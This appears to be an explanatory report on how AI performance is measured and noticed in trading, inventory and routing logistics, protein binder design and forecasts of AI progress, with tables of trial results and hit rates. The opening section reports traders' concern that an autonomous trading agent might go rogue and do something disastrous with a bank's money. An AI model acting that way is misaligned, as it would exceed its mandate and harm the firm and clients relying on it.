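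Professional traders also tend to mean language-model agents when they discuss whether AI will replace them. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, reported on November 20 that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because an agent might go rogue and because relationships between people are valuable. Neither reason is a claim that AI can't trade profitably. A bank might sensibly refuse to let an agent trade its money if the agent beats its traders on average but occasionally does something disastrous.

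Barnes (2026), in *FILS US 2026*, reports that bond traders at a 2026 conference in Boston also thought their obligations to clients should limit how far their firms went in adopting AI and automation, which was already under way. Since 2023, Aberdeen Investments has let some trades go through without a human trader, mainly low-value trades and those for index funds. A person would probably find these trades the dullest, and mistakes in them would usually cost the least.

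Some of the traders' bosses expect faster change. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, an undated Risk.net article, senior managers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset-management arm name hedging and bond trading among the areas most suited to automation. One of them wonders whether a firm might replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a risk manager. Trading records would be better evidence than either group's forecasts, since traders want to believe they are hard to replace and managers want lower costs.

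## Logistics: gains visible only in operating figures

Stock replenishment, like much other work in logistics, is tedious but easy to judge. Retailers make millions of ordering decisions, and a better system may improve each one by only about 1%. If tedium alone can make people overlook strong performance, logistics is the best place to look for examples.

### What a slightly better forecast is worth

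Suppose a shop buys sandwiches for £1, sells them for £3 and throws away any left over. It loses £1 on each leftover sandwich and misses £2 of profit for each customer who finds the shelf empty. The forecast is for 100 sales a day. Actual demand is 100 on half of days, 120 on a quarter and 80 on a quarter.

The standard way to choose the order is the newsvendor formula. It divides the profit on a sale by the sum of that profit and the loss on a leftover, which here gives 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds. The shop then orders the smallest number of sandwiches that covers demand with at least that probability. Here that number is 100, which is enough on 75% of days. Suppose a better forecast reduces the errors from 20 sandwiches to 18.

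| Demand | Share of days | Cost of error, old forecast | Cost of error, new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above forecast | 25% | £40 | £36 |
| As forecast | 50% | £0 | £0 |
| Below forecast | 25% | £20 | £18 |
| Average per day | | £15.00 | £13.50 |

The shop gains £1.50 a day, less than 1% of its profit on sandwiches, and its manager would never notice. A chain with 500 shops and 40 such products would gain about £11 million a year, spread over 7.3 million orders.

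### Amazon's randomised trial

In *Deep Inventory Management* (2022), Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues describe a neural network that decides how much stock Amazon should order. They trained it by replaying 104 weeks of past sales. They assumed that demand and competitors' prices didn't depend on how much Amazon had ordered, so they could calculate what a different order would have earned. When a product had been out of stock, they estimated the missed sales from how many people viewed its web page.

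In a 26-week trial, the researchers randomly assigned each of 10,000 products to the network or to Amazon's existing software, which used a newsvendor formula. Stock was about 12% lower (±6 percentage points) for the network's products, and revenue did not differ significantly.

The trial was randomised, which makes it better evidence than most companies publish about their own systems. But it compares one program with another, and the older program had a weakness that was easy to fix. In a simulation where perfect knowledge of the future would score 100, the newsvendor formula scored 65, the same formula with a simple correction for delivery times scored 74, and the network scored 79. Amazon might therefore have got much of the improvement without a neural network.

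### Alibaba's buyers and their replacements

Human buyers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba used to receive recommendations from software, which they could ignore. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in which a system whose decisions were final ran out of stock less often than the buyers while also holding less inventory.

Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* describes the contest, which ran from August 2020 to November 2021. A single buyer could be responsible for thousands of products, many of which rarely sold. Linwei Xin, one of the researchers, called this "a tedious process" in which it was easy to make mistakes. The algorithms were best at managing slow-selling products, such as toilet brushes, so buyers could concentrate on the best sellers. People were still needed for products with frequent promotions and for dealing with suppliers.

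This is good evidence that software can beat people at dull work as people actually do it. It doesn't show that the software was superhuman in the strict sense, because a buyer with thousands of products can't give each one much thought. The contest also took place during the pandemic, when buyers placed panicky orders as suppliers slowed down, so the software's lead may be smaller in normal times. The researchers estimated that the algorithms could add $19 million to $31 million a year to profits on goods with daily sales of $10 million, which is only 0.5% to 0.8% of sales.

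By October 2025 a newer system was ordering all the stock that Alibaba manages on its Tmall shopping site, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports several estimates of the system's benefits, which depend heavily on the method used. In a pilot on a tenth of imported products, the average time stock sat in a warehouse fell by 9.5 days more than for the other imports. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, and some of those would probably have improved anyway.

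When Alibaba extended the system to all imports, it simulated what its previous software would have done in the same month. The new system saved only one day on imports and two on domestic products, and ran out of stock about as often. The company valued the reduction in stock at 350 million yuan, which would save 13.3 million yuan (roughly $2 million) a year in the cost of capital. That is a tiny amount for a company with annual revenue of more than $100 billion.

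### Mathematics that nobody calls AI

Computers did this kind of work long before neural networks were used for it. Mathematicians published optimal ordering rules in the 1950s, and by the late 1990s programs could find the shortest possible route through more than 10,000 points, which no person could do by hand. Engineers call this optimisation, and people seldom count it as AI, though it can be called superhuman at least as fairly as many newer systems.

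Learned systems don't always beat the older methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes earlier research in which neural networks matched good ordering rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and often did worse than rules designed for the particular problem. Columbia Business School reports that many AI systems for managing stock make strange decisions and are unreliable in use.

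Alibaba's solution was to build an old rule into the network. The network uses past and forecast sales to set a target stock level, and the order is that target minus the stock the company already has or has on the way. In a test on past data, the same learning method without this structure ran out of stock on an extra 10% of days and kept goods about six days longer. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach at Amazon in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*. Crediting the results of such hybrids to machine learning alone would be misleading.

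### Rules that a machine wrote and people can read

Google's data centres face a packing problem. Each computing job needs some processor time and some memory, and a machine that runs out of one can't use what remains of the other. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write programs and an automatic test picks the best, found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines. The rule gives each available machine a score of

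−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

where c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −3, because the job would take half of each, making c and m both 0.5. A machine with 4 processors and 64 gigabytes free scores about −4.9, because the job would take half its processors but only an eighth of its memory. The job goes to the first machine, which avoids leaving the second with plenty of memory and few processors to use it.

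Google tested the rule in a simulation on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, then introduced it everywhere and measured the results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) puts the gain over the previous rule at 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, equivalent to seven extra machines for every thousand.

AlphaEvolve also improved the routes of workers who collect goods in a Polish warehouse run by FM Logistic. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) reports routes 10.4% more efficient than those of the company's previous software, and the new program is now in use. AlphaEvolve tested thousands of programs on a sample of 60 tours. The article doesn't mention a separate sample for the final comparison, so some of the improvement may be due to the chosen program happening to suit those 60 tours.

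A better-known claim about warehouse robots has even less evidence behind it. In mid-2025 Amazon announced that DeepFleet, an AI model for coordinating its robots, would cut their travel time by 10%, but did not say what it had compared. The technical paper, *DeepFleet* (2025), evaluates how well four versions of the model predict the robots' movements over the next minute. The best version's estimate of how much time robots lose to congestion was off by only 3.4%. These results don't measure time saved, though good predictions should help a company plan better routes.

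### Superhuman compared with whom

Nobody assigns jobs in a data centre by hand. Worah and Maas (2025), in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, compare the task to a game of Tetris in which decisions come up several times a second. It makes little sense to compare a program with the best person at this, but people write the rules for assigning jobs, so AlphaEvolve can be compared with engineers. Its rule beat the one they were using, though a strict test would give specialists the same simulator and enough time to improve their own rule.

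Ordering stock is different, because people could do it. If each of Alibaba's million combinations needed a one-minute decision every week, the company would need about 420 full-time buyers. Companies could therefore compare software with human buyers, but few would pay to do so. They usually compare new software with the software they already have, because they want to know whether it is better.

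### When drivers ignore the computed route

Delivery drivers often change the routes that software gives them. In 2021 Amazon and MIT released thousands of real delivery routes and challenged researchers to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their stops. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) reports that 229 teams entered.

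Drivers' routes differ systematically from the quickest ones, as *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) found in the same data. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) argues that experienced drivers may find more convenient routes because they have local knowledge that is hard to put into a program. A driver might know where it is easy to park, for instance. But *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) cites research showing that drivers tend to choose familiar routes, which aren't necessarily shorter or faster.

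The challenge couldn't settle who was right, because it scored each entry on how closely it matched the driver's route, so a better route would have lost marks. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) objects that the challenge ignored the cost of the routes, one of the main things delivery companies care about. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) points out that the drivers had started from routes computed by Amazon, and suggests that the software set the overall pattern and the drivers made only local changes.

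Amazon could test whether drivers improve on the software's routes by asking a random half of them to follow those routes exactly, then comparing the two groups' working hours, fuel use and failed deliveries.

The chemical company BASF also measured how well software imitates people. Planners in its agricultural business make thousands of decisions a day about production and stock, and can't easily see how each one affects the other sites. *How BASF manages thousands of supply chain decisions with AlphaEvolve’s agentic algorithms* (Priese and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes a simulation of the network whose later version reproduced past stock levels and production over 80% more accurately than its starting version. BASF hopes to use it to support its planners, but matching their past decisions doesn't show that the software would make better ones.

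### Language models in the Beer Game

Researchers have also tested general-purpose AI on managing stock in the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week they decide how much to order from the next business up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries usually take two weeks, so small changes in demand often grow into large swings in orders at the factory.

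In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles in the game to language models and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower than the student teams without help, and up to 80% lower in the best set-up. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower without help, while some older models' costs were about twice the students'. The paper cites research in which experienced managers did about as well as students at this game.

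The same model's results could vary widely between runs of the same game. Over 30 runs, GPT-5 mini had an average cost of 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. The reported savings imply that student teams averaged between 5,900 and 6,900, so that run was worse than a typical team's. Qwen's worst run cost 2,847, less than half the students' average. Taking a majority vote among 10 or 100 of the model's answers before each order didn't make its orders steadier, but further training did.

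*SupChain-Bench* (Guan, Liu and Cao, 2026) found large gaps in how reliably language models could carry out long sequences of steps, which is a different problem for agents that follow a company's own procedures. The test dates from February 2026, and newer models may well do better.

### How much attention these systems got

Evaluators have few tests of transport work but several of stock management. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of language-model agents, cites at least three others: Vending-Bench, RetailBench and AIM-Bench. But these evaluate general-purpose models, not the specialised networks that place orders at Amazon and Alibaba.

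Journalists sometimes report operating gains prominently. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* included the millions saved in computing costs in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon just deployed its one-millionth robot in its warehouses* led with the number of robots but also included the promised 10% cut in travel time in its headline. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, gave logistics less prominence, with FM Logistic's routes as one item in a long list that also covered quantum physics and mathematics.

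Nobody has systematically measured how much attention logistics systems get compared with equally large improvements in more exciting fields, so these examples can't establish that tedium hides logistics gains. Secrecy better explains at least one delay, because Google had used AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule for more than a year before telling the public in May 2025, and outsiders had no figures to examine until then.

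## Protein design: unreadable output with a laboratory test

Even a biologist can't tell whether a newly designed protein will work by reading its sequence. But unreadable output isn't enough by itself to hide a strong performance. AI's successes with proteins are among its most celebrated results, because biologists already had ways to test a protein without reading it.

### Why nobody can read a sequence

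A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Many proteins work by binding, or sticking to one particular molecule. Most antibody drugs for cancer work this way, as do the reagents in a pregnancy test, according to Adaptyv Bio, a Swiss company that makes and tests designed proteins.

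People can't tell a protein's shape by reading its sequence of letters, because amino acids far apart in the chain can end up side by side once it folds. They also can't find a good sequence by trying them all, since there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible chains of 100 amino acids.

Specialists make mistakes even when they can see a three-dimensional model. In *De novo design of high-affinity protein binders with AlphaProteo*, Zambaldi, La and colleagues (2024) tested whether their designed proteins touched the target where the model showed. They picked by eye one to three amino acids at the point of contact and replaced them. Almost every change weakened the binding, as expected, but a few strengthened it.

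Structure prediction works out a protein's shape from its sequence. Protein design starts with a job, such as sticking to a certain virus, and looks for a sequence that will do it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaProteo generates novel proteins for biology and health research* (2024) notes that prediction tools such as AlphaFold can't create new proteins by themselves. Researchers can check a predicted shape against the measured one, but a design problem may have many good answers, and the only way to find out whether a design works is to make the protein and test it.

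### The blind contest that AlphaFold won

Structure prediction had an unusually good test long before AI did it well. CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers collect the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but haven't published. Teams therefore can't look up the answers or train a program on them. They submit their predictions, and assessors compare these with the measured shapes.

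CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors calculate what percentage of the amino acids a prediction puts within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, then within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and average the four figures. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 94% and 98% at those distances would score 83.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in 2018. It produced highly accurate shapes for 24 of the 43 hardest targets, compared with 14 for the next best method. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of about 92 across all targets. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement, and announced that the problem was largely solved for single proteins. In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work, and David Baker of the University of Washington won the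 other half for designing new proteins.

AlphaFold's win at CASP is strong evidence that people can recognise superhuman ability even when its output is unreadable. Its rivals were specialists with their own software, and they knew within months of submitting their predictions that it had beaten them. But CASP existed because biologists badly wanted to know the shapes of proteins and had spent decades measuring them. The case doesn't show how quickly people would notice a similar advance in a field with no such test.

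Most predictions are never checked this way. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* describes a collection that the research organisation Biohub produced with its model ESMFold2. A laboratory could measure only a tiny fraction of these structures, so biologists have to rely on the model's record for the rest.

### From a target to a test tube

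A person or an AI system first chooses a target and the patch of its surface where the new protein should stick. Many systems then use diffusion, in which a neural network starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually moves them into a plausible shape that fits the patch. A second network, usually a version of ProteinMPNN, chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape.

BindCraft, a widely used program, works differently. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, it starts with a random sequence and uses AlphaFold2 to predict how that sequence and the target would fit together. It then repeatedly adjusts the sequence to increase AlphaFold2's confidence in the fit.

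Designers typically generate thousands of candidates this way and select a small number to test in the laboratory, according to *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*. They usually filter the candidates with a structure-prediction model, which estimates whether each one would attach to the target.

At Adaptyv Bio, machines turn each sequence into DNA and add it to a mixture of the parts that cells use to build proteins. They attach the finished protein to a sensor, wash the target over it at five concentrations, and measure how much sticks. The result is a number called K_D, the concentration of target at which half of the binding sites are occupied. At any concentration C, the occupied share is

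C / (C + K_D)

so a lower K_D means tighter binding. With 10 nanomolar of the target, a protein with a K_D of 10 nanomolar would have half its sites occupied, and one with a K_D of 90 would have a tenth.

Laboratory results still need interpretation. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026), two laboratories separately measured 1,235 designs and agreed in 89% of cases on whether a design bound. But laboratory tests are much better than software scores, which barely indicated that all 90 designs for MBP, a bacterial protein, would fail. The median score for those designs was only slightly below the median for the 90 designs for VEGF-A, a human protein involved in cancer, and 54 of the VEGF-A designs worked.

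### Hit rates before and after deep learning

The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind to their target. Methods that relied mainly on physics calculations generally had hit rates below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. Researchers therefore had to make and test thousands of designs. Zambaldi and colleagues compared AlphaProteo, Google DeepMind's design system, with the best earlier results for eight targets.

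| Target | Best earlier method | AlphaProteo |
|---|---|---|
| BHRF1 | 18% of 17 | 88% of 94 |
| IL-7RA | 17% of 95 | 25% of 94 |
| PD-L1 | 13% of 95 | 15% of 159 |
| Coronavirus spike | 1.6% of 63 | 12% of 172 |
| TrkA | 0.07% of 14,982 | 9% of 131 |
| IL-17A | 0.02% of 15,000 | 14% of 63 |
| VEGF-A | No published binder | 33% of 94 |
| TNFα | No published binder | 0% of 54 |

The improvement is very large for TrkA and IL-17A, where AlphaProteo needed about a hundred designs or fewer instead of 15,000. Elsewhere it is less certain. The earlier figure for the coronavirus spike comes from a single success, and the difference for PD-L1 could easily be due to chance. The researchers had also used PD-L1, TrkA and the spike while developing AlphaProteo, and they acknowledge that its results on those targets may overstate its performance. To their credit, they added TNFα because calculations suggested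 it would be extremely hard, and they reported that AlphaProteo failed on it completely.

The reported success rates of other systems are hard to compare. BindCraft's range from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. ByteDance's *SeedProteo* (2025) reports 70–80%, but on only two targets. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa* describes a campaign with over a million candidates for 133 targets and reports hit rates of "up to 63.5%", which doesn't tell readers the rate for a typical target. Chai Discovery reported in 2025 that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 system bound their targets. It tested up to 20 antibodies for each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of the targets.

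*BoltzGen* also counts targets instead of designs. It reports tests on nine targets chosen to be unlike any protein whose structure had been measured while bound to something else. With 15 or fewer designs tested per target, 66% of the targets got a good binder. This could come from a much lower hit rate per design than *SeedProteo*'s, even though the two results sound similar. If every design had an independent 7% chance of binding, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.93^15, or 66%.

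### An AI agent that runs the design software

By 2026 general-purpose AI could operate these specialised tools. Shanehsazzadeh, an Anthropic researcher, gave two of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, a list of targets and an account for renting computers. The models chose a site on each target, installed open-source design programs, ran them for one or two days, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. The laboratories made every design without knowing which model it came from.

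Of 1,320 designs for 15 targets, 354 (27%) bound their targets. Among the designs the models ranked first, 49% bound. Twelve of 150 designs bound TNFα, the target AlphaProteo had failed on two years earlier, although all 12 were variations on four basic shapes.

The average depends heavily on the choice of targets. Three of them (TREM2, VEGF-A and IL-7RA) supplied 175 of the 354 successes, and without them the hit rate would have been 17%. Anthropic could have reported 70% if it had tested only TREM2 and VEGF-A, or less than 2% if it had tested only MBP and an artificial protein called BBF-14. So there is good reason to distrust high hit rates from one or two targets, even if nobody has left out a failed experiment.

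The models also had a lot of human help before they started. Their instructions, about 16,000 words long, contained much of what an expert designer knows and detailed advice on managing a long project. Claude also analysed the results and drafted the paper, but Anthropic has published the laboratory data, so outsiders can check the counts.

### People and AI in open contests

Several open contests let us compare AI agents with human designers, though hardly anyone now designs binders without AI tools. In Adaptyv Bio's 2024 contest to design binders for EGFR, a protein involved in cancer, many entrants used BindCraft or the University of Washington's RFdiffusion, according to Cradle's *8x improvement in EGFR binding affinity*. These contests therefore measure how well people and AI agents use similar software.

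The most direct comparison was a 2026 hackathon in which AI agents and human teams designed binders for TREM2, a protein on the surface of immune cells. The Note's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder* reports that 12 of the agents' 35 designs bound (34%), as did 25 of the human teams' 65 (38%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the human teams produced the tightest binder.

Shanehsazzadeh compared Claude's later designs with entries to this and five other contests, which Adaptyv Bio had tested in the same laboratory.

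| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Contest entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Nipah virus protein | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Claude's lead is too large to be chance for the first four targets, but it could be chance for EGFR and 15-PGDH. For RBX1, the laboratory measured Claude's best design alongside the contest winner and found a K_D of 3.9 nanomolar for Claude's design and 45 for the winner. Further measurements gave about 7 nanomolar for Claude's design, which is still much tighter binding than the winner's.

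These comparisons favour Claude in several ways. The entrants included amateurs, and those in the 2024 contest had older software. Claude's reading list contained the results of four of the contests, all except those for latent GDF-8 and 15-PGDH. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* notes that Claude had instructions not to start from existing binders, and almost none of its designs resembled a known protein. But it could still have learned from those results which parts of a target to aim at and which programs had worked. On the two targets without that advantage, it won one comparison, though the laboratory had no control samples in it, and roughly tied the other.

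pharmaphorum's headline therefore claims more than the experiment can support. Shanehsazzadeh didn't give human experts the same tools and budget, and explicitly doesn't claim that Claude would beat them. Adaptyv Bio, which Anthropic paid for the tests, also went further than the paper. It described Claude's success rate on 15-PGDH as more than three times higher than that of earlier entries, which is true but compares one success with one success. In this field, specialists and journalists seem at least as likely to overstate a strong result as to overlook it.

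### A binder is not yet a medicine

A protein that sticks to its target may still do nothing useful. Nobody tested whether Claude's binders had any biological effect, or measured their shapes to see whether they attached where the models predicted. By contrast, researchers at the Francis Crick Institute in London confirmed that some of AlphaProteo's designs stopped the coronavirus from infecting cells in a dish.

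Contests have begun to test function too. In Bits to Binders, teams from 42 countries designed parts for CAR-T cells, immune cells that doctors modify to attack cancer. Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues report in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* that only 707 of the 12,000 designs, or 6%, clearly made the cells multiply in response to the intended target. Teams' hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4% even though powerful AI tools were available to everyone, so how people used the tools seems to have mattered a great deal.

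Existing drugs are also a tougher standard than earlier computer designs. Cradle, which won the EGFR contest's second round, reports that only two of the 400 designs tested bound more tightly than the cancer drug cetuximab. According to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*, the contest's best binder was made by improving an existing one and had a K_D of 1.21 nanomolar, compared with 82 nanomolar for the best binder created from scratch. Zambaldi and colleagues left antibodies out of their comparison, although most antibody drugs, after many rounds of laboratory improvement, bind more tightly than AlphaProteo's designs.

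Once a potential medicine binds its target, it must also be stable, easy to manufacture, effective in living cells and safe in patients. Adaptyv Bio expects each stage to be harder than the last. These later stages take far longer to test than binding does, so it will take longer to find out whether AI designs better medicines than people do.

### What safety evaluators test

Protein designers measure what their tools can do because they want to use them. There has been much less testing of whether someone could misuse the same tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Only 2.3% had any reported risk evaluation before release, and 3.2% had any documented safeguards. About two thirds of the models with a risk evaluation were leading language models such as GPT-5.2, which leaves roughly nine specialised biology models.

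The survey probably misses some private testing, since it relied mainly on published papers, which language models read and summarised. Many of the models may also pose so little danger that a special evaluation isn't worth the time. But 95% of the leading language models had safeguards, compared with only 1.4% of the others, a gap that reflects where regulators and the public have focused.

RAND, an American research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the specialised AI biological tools that matter most. They found 1,131 and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 received a "Red" rating, meaning high concern, and 15 an "Amber" rating, meaning they needed individual follow-up. More than 60% of the red-rated tools are open source, according to *Global Risk Index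 AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). The index helps evaluators decide which tools to examine more closely, and RAND is building an observatory to keep the assessments up to date.

Evaluators test general-purpose AI more often, but many of their biology tests have been multiple-choice. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concluded that such evaluations reveal only a limited amount. A model's answers to exam questions wouldn't show whether it could run a design program for two days and produce working proteins.

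Some newer tests give AI agents specialised tools. Kim and Romero (2026) created 76 design tasks for *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design*. On Romero Lab's public leaderboard, *BioDesignBench*, a human expert scores 61.2 and the best listed agent, built on the now outdated DeepSeek V3, scores 60.4. The agents used design-checking tools only 14% as intensively as experts did. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* likewise found that agents could use protein-design tools but were inconsistent.

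*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), tested seven leading models. Many scored about 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when they had to choose one for a realistic project. Most could operate the two tools they were given, though not reliably. Models from companies that keep their weights private often refused to answer, or safety filters blocked them. Their developers may have intended this, but it means a low score in such a test can reflect a refusal rather than a lack of ability.

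## Past surprises about AI and past overclaims

History can show whether people have tended to underrate or overrate machines, but people can record only the surprises they notice. Written forecasts partly avoid this problem because anyone can compare them with the outcome. However, people seldom choose to make forecasts about dull work.

### Formulas that matched or beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Nearly all the studies he collected were about predicting how well students would do, whether released prisoners would reoffend, or whether patients would recover from a severe mental illness.

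Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's accounts of several studies comparing human predictions with statistical ones. In one, 14 counsellors predicted the first-year grades of 543 new students after interviewing each for up to an hour. The formula used only a test score and the student's rank in high school. The counsellors had both, plus another test and two questionnaires, but the formula's average error was significantly smaller. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than the formula, and the other three were more accurate, but by margins that could be due to chance. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own still tended to do worse than the formula.

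Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, and formulas did about as well as experts or better in all but one. *Clinical vs. Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, formulas did substantially better than experts in 33–47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6–16%.

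Formulas typically have only a small advantage over human judgment. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites an average of 0.12 standard deviations across psychology, medicine, forensics and finance. In diagnosis there may be no advantage. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited number of studies that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment". Many of Meehl's comparisons were ties, which makes his finding easier to reconcile with this one. A formula that only matches clinicians' accuracy is still the better choice if a clerk can apply it in a minute.

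*Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence* quotes Daniel Kahneman as saying that clinical psychologists reacted to Meehl's book with "hostility and disbelief". In 1986 Meehl listed seven reasons why people still didn't accept his conclusions, including fear of losing work, professional pride and a feeling that equations dehumanise patients. Only one of the seven, "sheer ignorance", is a failure to notice. Anyone could read the formulas, and people could work them out by hand. People can therefore neglect a strong method long after researchers have published and debated the evidence for it. Meehl's list is his opinion, though, and he wasn't neutral.

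Some resistance to statistical models is easier to defend. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes clinical guidelines that advise against using such models to predict suicide. Critics point out that many of the patients a model flags will never die by suicide, and that most suicides occur among patients it doesn't flag. But the guidelines tell clinicians to make their own assessments instead, and the paper raises the question of whether those are any more accurate.

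### Forecasts and what happened

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest programs for the board game Go, guessed that a machine might need ten more years to beat a top player without a handicap. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Lee had expected to lose one game at most.

Forecasts about mathematics made in 2021 and 2022 were much too low, as the first and fourth rows of this table show.

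| Forecast made | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best score on MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 2021 | Best score on MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
| 2021 | Best score on altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| 2022 | Gold at the mathematical Olympiad by mid-2025 | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened |
| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
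| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Around the end of 2024 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |

In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) describes how his research group paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition math problems. The best score on MATH was then 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to pass 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt thought too optimistic, but it passed 50% in 2022. He also paid a separate group with a good forecasting record to predict the 2026 score, and the 2022 result was already higher than that group's middle estimate.

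Google released the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier. Steinhardt added in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the experts he had talked to had also underestimated progress. The forecasters did overestimate progress at recognising images subtly altered to fool the system.

The Olympiad forecasts come from a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four measures, and specialists gave 24.6%. Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology. The specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes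 of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 0.01 million. So a general tendency to underestimate technology can't explain their errors about AI.

People who followed AI closely did better later on. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom heard about the survey through an AI newsletter or its social media posts. Their median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, even though few of them could have solved one. They could extrapolate from published scores, which may matter more than being able to judge the answers. Their forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, and too low for Cybench, which tests hacking. Their largest error was on the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16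 billion by the end of the year but which reached $30.4 billion.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tetlock and Karger surveyed 339 experts about these problems in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, published in November 2025. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The chance by 2030 was 20%, according to Bazir in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*.

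In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If the experts had spread their 20% evenly over the years to 2030, they would have given this less than a 4% chance of happening so soon. One event can't prove a forecast wrong, but this one suggests that the experts underestimated AI, as earlier forecasts about mathematics did.

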